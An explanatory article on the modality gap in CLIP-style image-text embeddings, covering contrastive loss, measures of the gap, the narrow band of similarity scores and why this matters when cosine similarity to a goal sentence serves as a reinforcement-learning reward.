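# The image-text modality gap in CLIP embeddings and its effect on similarity rewards

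## How does CLIP turn a sentence into a reward?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well a picture and a sentence match. OpenAI released it in 2021, and other groups have since built many similar models, called contrastive image-text models or CLIP-style models. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains AI agents by rewarding good behaviour, use the score as a reward. They write the goal as a sentence, and the agent's reward rises as its camera image matches that sentence more closely. However, CLIP places images and sentences in separate regions of the space where it compares them, which researchers call the modality gap, and even a good match gets a low score. How much this matters for a reward depends on how CLIP computes the score and which scores the agent compares.

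### From a picture and a sentence to one number

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers or more. Image and text embeddings have the same number of entries, so a picture and a sentence become two points in one space. Dividing each embedding by its length then puts it at distance 1 from the origin, so only its direction carries information.

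Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors of length 1, it equals their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and -1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

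CLIP learns to place a photograph of a dog near the words "a dog" only through training. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. In *CLIP*, the page that introduced the model, OpenAI describes the task as predicting which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets came with a given image in the dataset. Nobody has to label the data, because the texts that belong to other images serve as the wrong answers.

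The loss function, the quantity that training drives down, makes this precise. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of reinforcement learning methods, write it in two halves. Take a batch of N matching pairs, and let c(i, j) be the cosine similarity between image i and text j. For each image i, the first half compares all the texts:

L_image(i) = −log( exp(c(i, i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(c(i, j)/τ) )

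For each text i, the second half compares all the images:

L_text(i) = −log( exp(c(i, i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(c(j, i)/τ) )

The loss for the batch is the average of both halves over all N pairs. The fraction inside the logarithm is a softmax, which turns a set of similarities into shares that add up to 1. The loss is 0 when the matching partner's share is 1, and it grows as that share shrinks. A small temperature τ magnifies small differences between similarities. CLIP learned a τ of 0.01 in training, which amounts to multiplying every similarity by 100. The model in OpenAI's *CLIP* repository returns cosine similarities already multiplied by 100.

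A batch of three pairs shows the arithmetic. The similarities below are invented, though their size is typical of CLIP.

| | "a dog" | "a cat" | "a diagram" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Photo of a cat | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Drawing of a diagram | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The first half of the loss compares each image with all three texts, along the rows. For the dog photo, the similarities times 100 are 27, 25 and 18. The softmax gives "a dog" a share of 0.88, "a cat" 0.12 and "a diagram" almost nothing, so the loss for this image is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. The losses for the other two rows are smaller, 0.018 for the cat and close to 0 for the diagram, because the right text leads by a wider margin. The second half compares each text with all three images, down the columns. Under "a dog" the values are 27, 24 and 16, which gives the right photo a share of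 0.95 and a loss of about 0.05. The loss is about the same for "a cat" and about 0.001 for "a diagram". The six losses average about 0.04. Training then adjusts both encoders to lower this average, mostly by moving the dog photo away from "a cat" and closer to "a dog".

### States, rewards and a goal in words

In reinforcement learning, the environment is in some state at each timestep, such as the position and speed of every joint of a simulated robot. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less, as in r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return. The reward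 is therefore the only description of the task that the agent gets.

Someone has to supply that description, which is hard for many tasks. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos et al., 2023) uses a simulated humanoid robot whose standard task is to stand up. The simulator has a hand-written reward for this task, based on the height of the robot's centre of mass, but no comparable formula for kneeling, doing the splits or sitting in the lotus position. An engineer could try to write one for kneeling from joint angles and contact points, but would probably need several attempts before the robot stopped finding postures that satisfy the formula without looking like kneeling. The other established method is to train a reward model on people's judgements of the agent's behaviour, which is expensive because it requires so many judgements.

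Rocamonde and colleagues replaced both with the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling". The simulator renders the current state s as an image, and the image encoder turns that image into a unit-length embedding x(s). The text encoder turns the sentence into a unit-length embedding g. The reward is their cosine similarity:

r(s) = x(s) · g

The basic text-goal reward is higher when an image matches the sentence better (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023, *VLM-RM*). The goal stays the same throughout training, so CLIP encodes the sentence only once. Images need encoding throughout, so the team ran them through CLIP in batches drawn from the agent's stored experience. Two standard learning algorithms, Deep Q-Network and Soft Actor-Critic, then used the resulting rewards in place of the environment's own. CLIP itself does not change during training, which is what "zero-shot" means in the paper's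 title.

Unlike earlier methods, this one used an unmodified CLIP model and one sentence, which promised to remove the need to collect data as well as the need to write a reward formula. According to Rocamonde and colleagues, Mahmoudieh and colleagues were the first to make CLIP encoders work as a reward for robot tasks described in language, in 2022, but only after fine-tuning the image encoder on a dataset built for the purpose. Fan and colleagues trained their own CLIP model for the computer game Minecraft on a large amount of data from the game. Cui and colleagues used CLIP unmodified and rewarded robots for matching a goal image, but had only limited success when the goal was a sentence.

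A similarity reward is also attractive for learning because it has a value in every state, whereas a reward that is 0 everywhere except at the goal gives an agent no guidance until it reaches the goal by accident. Klissarov and colleagues credit this density with much better exploration in open-ended environments such as Minecraft. Lindner and colleagues were also interested in the set-up as a safety problem. They saw it as a toy version of schemes in which one trained model oversees another, and wanted to know how reliable the overseer remains when an agent optimises against it.

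The formula is still in use. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a method for self-driving cars, and *MARVL* (2026), a method for robot manipulation, both start from the raw cosine similarity and then try to improve on it, as Rocamonde and colleagues did. *MARVL* describes the formula as a common choice for a reward from a vision-language model, a model that handles both images and text.

A text-goal reward also inherits the encoders' weaknesses. When OpenAI first tested CLIP, the model did only slightly better than random guessing at counting the objects in a picture and at judging how close the nearest car was. Its results also varied with the wording of the text, enough that OpenAI recommended some trial and error with phrasing. A goal such as "three blocks in the box" or "the gripper is close to the handle" requires the kind of judgement at which that first CLIP was weakest, and processing the score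 afterwards cannot recover information that the embedding lacks.

### Along the row and down the column

People usually use CLIP for zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into categories without any training on those categories. The user writes a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", computes the similarity between the image and each sentence, and picks the category whose sentence is most similar.

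OpenAI's code page has two worked examples. In the first, the image is a diagram of CLIP, and the candidate texts are "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". The softmax gives them 99.3, 0.4 and 0.3 per cent. These percentages are so far apart largely because the cosine similarities are multiplied by 100 before the softmax. Undoing the softmax shows that "a diagram" beat "a dog" by only about 0.055 in cosine similarity. The second example compares one small photo with 100 labels. "Snake" comes first with 65.3 per cent, ahead of "turtle" with 12.3, and their cosine similarities differ by about 0.017. The overall level of the similarities does not affect either result, because each example uses a single image.

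In the table of three pairs, classification compares the scores in a row, which belong to one image and several sentences. A text-goal reward uses the scores in a column, because the sentence stays fixed throughout training while the image changes with each step the agent takes. The agent learns to prefer the states whose images score highest.

The two readings of the table can give conflicting results. Suppose the dog photo scored 0.05 higher against every sentence for a reason unrelated to dogs, such as sharper focus. Its row would then be 0.32, 0.30 and 0.23. The classification would not change, since "a dog" would still win by 0.02 and have a share of 0.88. But in the column for "a cat", the dog photo would now score 0.30 and the cat photo 0.28, so an agent with the goal "a cat" would earn more reward by showing the dog.

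A proof in *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026), a study of image-text retrieval, gives this a general form for two caption embeddings of equal length. If m is their average and d is half their difference, the captions are m + d and m − d. An image x scores x·m + x·d against the first caption and x·m − x·d against the second. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels the shared part, x·m, and leaves 2x·d. When two images, x and y, are scored against the first caption, the difference is (x − y)·m + (x − y)·d, so the shared part remains. It favours whichever image is closer to what the captions have in common, regardless of what distinguishes them. For "a humanoid robot kneeling" and "a humanoid robot standing", the common part is roughly "a humanoid robot". A clear frame of a standing robot could therefore outscore a frame of a half-hidden kneeling robot, even against the "kneeling"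 caption.

CLIP is partly trained for the second kind of comparison, because the L_text half of the loss holds a text fixed and compares images. But the images in a training batch are drawn at random from a collection of internet pictures, so the incorrect images for a caption about a kneeling robot mostly show unrelated things. The reward has to rank thousands of frames from a simulator, all showing the same robot against the same background.

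The standard test closest to a text-goal reward is text-to-image retrieval, in which a sentence is the search query for a collection of images. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents it alongside zero-shot classification as a second use of the same two encoders. The user encodes every image in the collection, computes each one's similarity to the query, and ranks the images by the result. A text-goal reward is computed the same way, apart from the choice of images. The usual measure of retrieval is Recall@K, the probability that the correct image is among the K highest-ranked. For instance, *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) reports it for K of 1, 5 and 10 on 1,000 test images from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs.

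Retrieval scores need some care as evidence about rewards. Researchers often report scores for both image-to-text and text-to-image search, but the difference between them doesn't isolate the accuracy lost by comparing across images. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) notes that Flickr30K and COCO, another widely used collection, have five captions for each image. An image-to-text search therefore has five right answers and a text-to-image search has one, which makes the first easier regardless of the embeddings. Recall@K also ignores most of the ranking. It measures only whether a correct photo came near the top, while an agent still far from its goal depends on the order of all the mediocre states below it.

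A table like the three-pair example, but with frames from the agent's own environment, comes closer to what a reward requires. *MARVL* includes one for five robot tasks, among them opening a door, opening a drawer and pushing an object, with camera images as rows and instructions as columns. With the original CLIP, the diagonal of matching pairs is weak, and many mismatched pairs score high.

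## What is the modality gap, and how narrow is the band of scores?

CLIP typically gives a photo and its own caption a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, partly because of the modality gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named the gap in *Mind the Gap* and showed that it appears in several kinds of two-encoder model.

Researchers tested four models that each pair text with another kind of data: CLIP uses photos, VideoCLIP uses videos, ConVIRT uses medical images, and CLASP uses amino-acid sequences, the chains that make up proteins. They passed matching pairs through each model and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. In every model, the two kinds of data formed separate clouds. The clouds were already separate in models with random weights, so training cannot be the whole cause.

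Flattened plots distort distances, so the team also measured the gap in CLIP's full embedding space, using 5,000 photos from COCO and their captions. Let m_I be the average of the image embeddings and m_T the average of the text embeddings. The gap vector is the difference between them:

Δ = m_I − m_T

The distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding was 0.82. It can range from 0, when the two averages coincide, to 2, when all image embeddings are at one point on the unit sphere and all text embeddings are at the opposite point.

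### A narrow cone for each encoder

Image and text embeddings can stay apart only if neither set spreads over the whole sphere. The embeddings from one encoder all point in roughly the same direction, like lines inside a cone, which Liang and colleagues call the cone effect. They measured the cosine similarity between every two of the 5,000 photos and between every two captions. The average was 0.47 for photos and 0.51 for captions. The lowest was 0.05 for photos and 0.01 for captions, so every pair was less than 90 degrees apart.

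An average similarity of 0.47 between unrelated photos means their embeddings lie in a narrow part of the space. CLIP's embeddings here have 512 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. The similarity of random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. The average for unrelated photos is therefore about ten standard deviations higher.

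The length of the average image embedding, |m_I|, measures how narrow the cone is. It would be near 0 if the embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, because they would cancel out, and 1 if they were all identical. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings* (Restrepo, Martins and colleagues, 2026) reports this length for eight datasets. With CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, it was 0.69 for COCO photos, 0.86 for indoor scenes, 0.97 for chest X-rays and 0.99 for photographs of the retina. The cone is narrower when the pictures are more alike. The frames an agent sees in a simulator, with one robot against one background, are probably closer to the X-rays than to COCO.

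### Three measures of the gap

The length of Δ is the simplest and most common measure of the gap. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) list several weaknesses of this measure in *Two Effects, One Trigger*. It ignores how much of the sphere a model uses, so a distance of 0.8 means less when the embeddings are widely spread than when they are tightly packed. A few entries of the embedding can also dominate it. In the models they examined, most entries had similar averages for images and texts, but a handful differed greatly. Finally, it compares averages and ignores which text belongs to which image, so shuffling the captions among the photos would not change it.

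As an alternative, Schrodi and colleagues propose the relative modality gap, or RMG. It uses the distance d(u, v) = (1 − u·v)/2, which runs from 0 to 1. Let A be the average distance between an image and its own text. Let B be the average distance between two different images or two different texts. Then:

RMG = A / (A + B)

The RMG lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, an image is as far from its own text as two unrelated items of the same kind are from each other. If matching pairs have a similarity of 0.30, and we use Liang and colleagues' similarities of 0.47 between photos and 0.51 between captions, then A (the distance between matching pairs) is 0.35, B (the average distance between items of the same kind) is about 0.26, and the RMG is 0.58. On these figures, a photo is closer to an unrelated photo than to its own caption.

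The RMG uses the similarity of matching image-text pairs but ignores mismatched pairs. A model that gave every photo-caption pair a similarity of 0.30 would have the same RMG as one that gave 0.30 only to matching pairs.

A third approach is to train a linear classifier to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. The classifier draws a flat boundary through the space, and its accuracy is the share of embeddings that fall on the correct side. The task is easy for CLIP-style models, and Schrodi and colleagues found that two entries of the embedding were enough to separate images from texts perfectly. Accuracy can reach 100 per cent whether the gap is wide or slight, so it doesn't measure the gap's size. It can also be low when the two clouds don't touch, for example if the texts form a shell around the images.

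The distance between averages would miss that shell too, so *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) also compares the clouds as a whole. One of its measures finds the distance from each image and each caption to its tenth-nearest image, then checks whether the image distances and caption distances overlap. Another is the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one cloud has to move to become the other. Different measures can rank models differently. On LAION, a large collection of image-text pairs from the web, OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 (an open reproduction of CLIP) has a much smaller distance between averages than CLIP ViT-B/32 (0.51 against 0.72) but a slightly larger Wasserstein distance (0.70 against 0.68).

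### From the gap to the average score

The length of Δ has one advantage over the other measures, which is that it connects directly to the similarity scores. Squaring it gives:

|Δ|² = |m_I|² + |m_T|² − 2 m_I·m_T

Each term on the right is an average cosine similarity. The first, |m_I|², is the average over all pairs of images, because the dot product of an average with itself is the average of all the dot products. (This counts each image paired with itself, which makes almost no difference with 5,000 images.) In the same way, |m_T|² is the average over all pairs of texts. The last dot product, m_I·m_T, is the average over all 25 million combinations of a photo and a caption. Only one in 5,000 of these is a matching pair, so m_I·m_T is in effect the average score of a random pair. Solving for it gives:

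m_I·m_T = (|m_I|² + |m_T|²)/2 − |Δ|²/2

With the figures from Liang and colleagues, the first part is (0.468 + 0.508)/2 = 0.488, and the second, half the squared length of the gap, is 0.82²/2 = 0.336. Subtracting the second from the first gives an average score of about 0.15 for a random pair. If the gap were 0 and the cones stayed as narrow, the average would be about 0.49, the same as for two unrelated photos.

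The calculation is an illustration, because the three figures may not describe the same embeddings. The gap of 0.82 comes from CLIP's final, length-1 embeddings, and Liang and colleagues name ViT-B/32 as the model in an experiment that starts from this gap. They took the similarities of 0.47 and 0.51 from "the final layer" of CLIP's image and text transformers, without naming the version. CLIP then projects the transformers' outputs into the shared space, and the paper doesn't specify whether the similarities were measured before or after that projection.

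Later measurements suggest that the mismatch, if there is one, is small. Dhimoïla and colleagues also found a gap of 0.82 for CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO. Restrepo and colleagues measured an average image embedding with a length of 0.691 for the same model on COCO photos, and the square of that length, 0.477, is close to 0.468. Their text figure does not help because it comes from questions about the photos, not captions.

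### Gaps in newer models

Dhimoïla and colleagues measured six models on three datasets. Four are the smaller (ViT-B/32) and larger (ViT-L/14) versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP, and the other two are Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2. SigLIP replaces CLIP's softmax loss with one computed separately for each image-text pair, and SigLIP 2 combines several training objectives. The table gives the length of Δ on each dataset and half the squared gap on COCO, which is how far the average random score falls below the average similarity within each modality. The last column is Recall@1 on COCO, in batches of 256 pairs and averaged over both search directions.

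| Model | Gap, LAION | Gap, COCO | Gap, ImageNet | Half the squared gap, COCO | Recall@1, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| SigLIP | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| SigLIP 2 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

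Newer models have not closed the gap, and the two Google models have the widest. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes a pronounced gap as common in CLIP-style models. Embedding size does not seem to matter much. Liang and colleagues trained four small models with embeddings of 64 to 512 entries, and the gap was 0.34 or 0.35 in each.

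The gap depends more on the data. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 has a gap of 0.51 on LAION, the kind of web data it was trained on, and 0.77 on ImageNet. A gap measured on COCO is therefore a poor estimate of the gap between simulator frames and a goal sentence, which a researcher would have to measure in that environment.

The wider gap in SigLIP models also lowers their scores. For SigLIP, Restrepo and colleagues measured average embeddings of length 0.702 for COCO photos and 0.743 for the questions about them. Combined with the gap of 1.04, these lengths give an average score of about −0.02 for random image-text pairs. This estimate is rough because Dhimoïla and colleagues measured the gap with captions, not questions. Captions are more varied than short questions, at least in CLIP, and if that also holds for SigLIP, the estimate would be lower still. Unrelated pairs tend to have low positive scores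 in CLIP, while in SigLIP their scores probably centre on zero or just below it, so a threshold such as "0.25 means the goal is reached" would not carry over from one model to the other.

### How much the scores can vary

The gap helps to fix the level of the scores. Their spread depends on other things, including the width of the image cone. For a fixed goal sentence g, the score of an image x splits into two parts:

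x·g = m_I·g + (x − m_I)·g

The first part is the same for every image, so all the variation in scores comes from the second. Since the embeddings have length 1, the average squared distance between an image embedding and m_I is 1 − |m_I|². The standard deviation of the scores therefore cannot exceed √(1 − |m_I|²) for any sentence. With CLIP ViT-B/32, this limit is 0.72 for COCO photos and 0.17 for the retinal photographs.

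Actual scores vary much less than the ceiling, because images differ from one another in many ways that have nothing to do with the sentence. If the variation were spread evenly over all 512 dimensions, the standard deviation would be the ceiling divided by √512, which is 0.032 for the COCO photos and 0.007 for the retinal ones. Real embeddings do not spread evenly, so these numbers only indicate the scale. Still, nearly identical frames are likely to have a narrow band of scores. This calculation does not depend on the size of the gap, so even a model with no gap could give an agent a nearly constant reward.

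### Right and wrong within the band

Poor separation of right from wrong captions is independent of the cone effect, the gap between the cones, and the narrow band of scores, though the four are easy to confuse. To see this, suppose the COCO captions are shuffled so that each photo's official match is another photo's caption. The shuffle doesn't change the image cone, the text cone, or the gap between them. The full set of 25 million photo-caption scores is also the same, so the band keeps its position and width. But the model now almost never picks the official match.

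CLIP can also do very well at its original training task, matching photos to captions, with scores in a narrow band. Suppose a photo scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.15 with each of the 32,767 wrong captions it is compared with in training. CLIP multiplies the scores by 100 before the softmax, so the lead of 0.15 becomes 15 and the right caption gets a probability of 0.99.

In the table, SigLIP has a much wider gap on COCO than CLIP ViT-B/32, yet it ranks the right partner first more often, 81 per cent of the time against 71. Schrodi and colleagues found that, among 98 models, those with wider gaps did slightly better at retrieval and classification. They attribute this to other factors, such as larger models and more training data, and do not think the gap itself helps.

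CLIP has more trouble with small differences in meaning. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) scored 22,000 images with CLIP ViT-B/32, once with a human-written caption and once with an altered copy. Most alterations changed a colour, number, size or position, such as turning a red fence blue. Others reordered or dropped sentences, or attached the end of another image's caption. The median score fell from 0.303 for the real captions to 0.294 for the altered ones. If the COCO estimate of about 0.15 for the difference between random and matching pairs holds for these images too, the drop is about 6 per cent of that difference.

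This weakness comes partly from the length of the captions, which averaged 150 words. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), and in 43 per cent of the pairs the alteration came after that point, so the score did not change at all. A goal such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" fits within the limit, so a text-goal reward avoids this problem. But truncation does not explain all of the insensitivity, because the score fell by less than 0.008 in three quarters of the pairs.

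Even a difference of 0.009 is useful for classification. Multiplied by 100, it becomes 0.9, which gives the true caption a softmax probability of 0.71 against the false one. In a text-goal reward, though, a detail that changes the score by 0.009 is mixed in with the effects of everything else that changes from frame to frame.

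## Why does contrastive training leave images and text apart?

In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) prove that with very many pairs the contrastive loss is lowest when every image embedding coincides with its own text's embedding and the pairs spread evenly over the sphere. Training should therefore close the gap in principle, but trained models stop well short of this. Researchers have attributed the remaining gap to the encoders' starting positions, the low temperature in the loss, and captions that describe only a small part of each image.

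### Two encoders, two starting points

An encoder with random weights already maps its inputs into a narrow cone. Liang and colleagues passed COCO photos through an untrained vision transformer, the type of network in CLIP's image encoder, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.72 between photos. Captions in an untrained text encoder averaged 0.67, and random noise inputs also produced a cone. Both averages are higher than after training, so the cones start out narrower.

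The nonlinear functions between a network's layers cause its outputs to fall within a narrow cone. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with 0, so two outputs can never point in opposite directions. Liang and colleagues proved that a wide layer with random weights followed by ReLU very probably raises the cosine similarity of two inputs, unless they are nearly parallel already, so the cone narrows with depth. Networks without nonlinear functions showed little of the effect. The random weights also determine where the cone points. When 25 copies of one network were given different random weights, they put the same data into 25 different cones. CLIP's two encoders start with different weights, so their outputs start in different cones.

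To measure how much the initial gap affects the final one, researchers trained two CLIP models from scratch on COCO with τ at 0.01. The unmodified model started with a gap of 1.19 and ended at 1.30. In the other, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which cut the initial gap to 0.04, but it still ended at 0.75. The initial gap therefore accounts for part of the final gap, but training also opened a wide gap from almost nothing.

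### What a low temperature favours

Liang and colleagues tested whether the contrastive loss explains the gap. They moved trained CLIP image and text embeddings of 5,000 COCO pairs towards each other along the gap vector and recomputed the loss at each distance. At a temperature of τ = 0.01, the loss was lowest at the existing gap of 0.82 and rose as the gap closed. At higher temperatures this rise gradually disappeared, and closing the gap lowered the loss.

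The shift experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. A trained model sits near a low point of its own loss, so shifting all its embeddings is likely to raise the loss in any direction, and the encoders could not readjust. The fine-tuning test, which continued CLIP's training on COCO at six temperatures from 0.01 to 1, did let them readjust. Higher temperatures produced narrower gaps, and at 0.1 and 1 the gap shrank greatly or closed.

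In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen removed language and the separate starting points by training two image encoders that began with identical weights and then learned independently. Each training pair was two views of the same handwritten digit, each randomly rotated, cropped and blurred with noise. With the temperature τ fixed at 0.01, the encoders' average embeddings ended 0.75 apart. The distance was smaller at higher temperatures, falling steadily to 0.07 at τ = 0.09 and staying about level above that. A linear classifier could tell the two encoders' outputs apart perfectly at low temperatures but did no better than chance at high ones.

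Their explanation starts from the loss for one image. Let a be its similarity to its own text, a_j its similarity to text j in the batch (its own included), and m the average of the a_j. The loss is:

L = −a/τ + log Σ_j exp(a_j/τ)

Subtracting m from every similarity changes nothing, because the first term rises by m/τ and the second falls by the same amount:

L = −(a − m)/τ + log Σ_j exp((a_j − m)/τ)

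As τ approaches 0, the largest term in the sum dwarfs the others, and the logarithm approaches (max_j a_j − m)/τ. The average m cancels, which leaves:

L ≈ (max_j a_j − a)/τ

If the image's own text has the highest similarity, the loss is about 0. If another text beats it by 0.02, the loss at τ = 0.01 is about 2. When the encoders cannot correct this ranking, perhaps because two captions fit the photo equally well, training can still reduce the loss by pulling all the similarities towards their average m, replacing each similarity a_j with m + s(a_j − m) for some s between 0 and 1. The order stays the same, but the 0.02 shortfall, and with it the loss, shrinks by the factor s. The loss for correctly ranked images stays close to 0.

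At a realistic temperature, shrinking raises the loss on correctly ranked images. The invented example below has two images with three texts each, at τ = 0.01 and s = 0.5, and lists each image's own text first.

| | Similarities before | Loss before | Similarities after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly ranked image | 0.28, 0.30, 0.10 | 2.13 | 0.253, 0.263, 0.163 | 1.31 |
| Correctly ranked image | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.00005 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.007 |
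| Average | | 1.06 | | 0.66 |

For the correctly ranked image, halving the right text's lead over its nearest rival barely raises the loss. The remaining lead of 0.05 becomes 5 after division by τ = 0.01, so the right text still has e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of that rival. At τ = 0.1, the same lead would give it only 1.65 times the weight. Even at τ = 0.01, shrinking the differences helps only up to a point, because three equal similarities would give both images a loss of log 3, or 1.10.

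This argument explains the narrow spread of similarities better than it explains the gap. Adding the same constant to every similarity leaves the loss unchanged, so the limit doesn't explain why scores cluster around 0.15 rather than 0.9. A low temperature also doesn't always force the encoders far apart. With a loss that also contrasts embeddings from the same encoder, Mager and colleagues got a gap of only 0.12 on COCO from a starting temperature of 0.02.

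### Captions that leave out most of the picture

The limit argument depends on pairs that the encoders cannot rank correctly, and such pairs are common with ordinary captions. A photo of a dog on a beach at sunset might be captioned "our dog", "sunset" or "holiday in Wales". The photo doesn't determine which, so the image encoder cannot place it right next to its caption. Schrodi and colleagues call this information imbalance and consider it the main cause of the gap. In their account, once the matching pairs are as close as they can get, the loss can still fall by pushing mismatched pairs apart. Because the loss contrasts images only with texts, this pushes the two sets away from each other.

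The researchers tested the idea on images of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. Every caption named the digit. They kept the images the same and varied how many of the other five properties the captions mentioned. The gap narrowed as the captions became more complete. With complete captions, training closed even the large initial gap, which is hard to explain if the starting cones are the main cause.

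Fuller captions also gave a smaller gap with real photographs. Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on about 9 million pairs from CC12M, a collection of web images with captions. One model saw whole captions, one saw halves and one saw quarters. Their comparison of models trained on filtered and unfiltered web data is harder to interpret. In one medium-sized collection, discarding poor pairs reduced the gap on COCO from 0.77 to 0.48, but filtering also makes a dataset smaller, and among the unfiltered models, the two trained on the most data had the widest gaps.

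Imbalance may also account for much of the separation between Mager's two digit encoders, because one random view of a digit may lack a stroke that the other shows. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, had already found a gap in an idealised setting without mismatched pairs or different kinds of data, and proposed calling it a "contrastive gap". Schrodi and colleagues repeated the test by training two image encoders with identical starting weights on identical COCO images. The gap was 0.058, and it rose to 0.265 when they randomly cropped the second image half of the time. Their networks and images differ from Mager's, so the sizes aren't directly comparable, but differences between the paired inputs clearly affect the gap.

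### A gap works like a higher temperature

The missing link between a narrow spread and a gap comes from Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*. In their model, every image embedding has the same extra entry γ and every text embedding has −γ. To keep the length at 1, the rest of each embedding, h, shrinks by √(1 − γ²). The similarity of an image and a text is then:

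x·g = (1 − γ²) h_x·h_g − γ²

The −γ² term is the same for every pair, so it cancels in the softmax, leaving h_x·h_g multiplied by (1 − γ²)/τ. Widening the gap therefore shrinks all the differences between scores, as raising the temperature does.

A gap can open early in training, when most pairs are still mismatched. Shrinking the differences between similarity scores lowers the loss on wrong rankings, and moving the image and text embeddings apart is one way to shrink them. Yaras and colleagues prove that random embeddings produce a large gap-widening effect, and in their test with 100 random starts on COCO pairs, the gap widened in the first ten steps. Liang and colleagues had seen the same dependence on errors in a small simulation of six image-text pairs on a sphere. When two pairs were mismatched, closing the gap raised the loss at low temperature, but this barrier disappeared once the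 mismatches were removed.

An experiment by Schrodi and colleagues supports the idea that a wider gap can substitute for a higher temperature. They took the model trained on whole CC12M captions and fine-tuned two copies of it on a quarter of each caption. Shorter captions make the correct match less certain, which favours more even softmax probabilities. One copy could adjust its temperature, while the other's was frozen. Both ended with similarly even probabilities, but the gap widened much more in the copy with the frozen temperature.

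### Why the gap stays after the pairs match

Once the pairs match, larger similarity differences lower the loss, so training should close the gap again. According to Yaras and colleagues, this happens extremely slowly when the temperature is learned, because lowering τ also magnifies the differences. The loss on correctly matched pairs soon becomes so small that little pressure to close the gap remains. They prove that the gap cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/log(t)², where t is training time. Between 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps, 1/log(t)² falls only to a quarter of its value. A CLIP model they trained for 10,000 steps on 2,048 COCO pairs followed the predicted curve.

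The theory describes how slowly the gap closes better than it describes the gap's size. In the model, γ falls at least as fast as the square of the temperature τ. CLIP's temperature fell from 0.07 to 0.01 during training, so γ should have ended at no more than 1/49 of its starting value, yet CLIP still has a gap of 0.82. Real encoders and training procedures evidently depart from the smooth descent that the proof assumes.

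Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, instead follow the forces on individual embeddings. Training pulls each text towards its own image and pushes it away from all the images in proportion to the softmax shares. If the shares a text receives from all the images in the batch add up to more than 1, the push is stronger than the pull and the text moves away from the images. If they add up to less than 1, the text moves closer. Texts on the side of the cloud nearest the images receive larger totals, so that side moves back, the far side moves forward, and the cloud flattens along the direction of the gap. When every text's total reaches 1, the forces along that direction cancel, and training then aligns the two clouds in all the other directions without closing the gap. In simulations that began with two tight clusters, the loss fell almost to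 0 while a gap remained.

In *The Geometry of Compromise* (April 2026), Liu, Yang and colleagues split the loss into an attraction term for the matching pair and a repulsion term for the whole batch, and argue that repulsion dominates because each pair faces N − 1 wrong ones. The number of wrong pairs alone doesn't establish this. Each image's softmax weights over the texts add up to 1 however many texts there are, so the average total weight per text is always exactly 1. Once the image and text clouds are flat along the gap direction, the batch as a whole has no net push in that direction. Adding wrong texts does have a separate effect, which is to raise the lead in similarity that the right text needs to reach the same loss.

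Yi and colleagues reject the cones as a cause, proving that the gap goes to zero at the minimum of the loss even if both sets of embeddings must stay in cones. A gap remains only if images and texts lie in different subspaces, flat slices of the space with fewer dimensions, in which case it shrinks to the smallest possible angle between the subspaces. CLIP's COCO embeddings leave some dimensions unused, which is consistent with this explanation. But the proof assumes the subspaces are different, so it doesn't explain why the encoders put images and texts in different ones. Chowers and colleagues also produced a gap from clusters that initially varied equally in every direction, so a gap can form even if the embeddings don't start out confined to subspaces.

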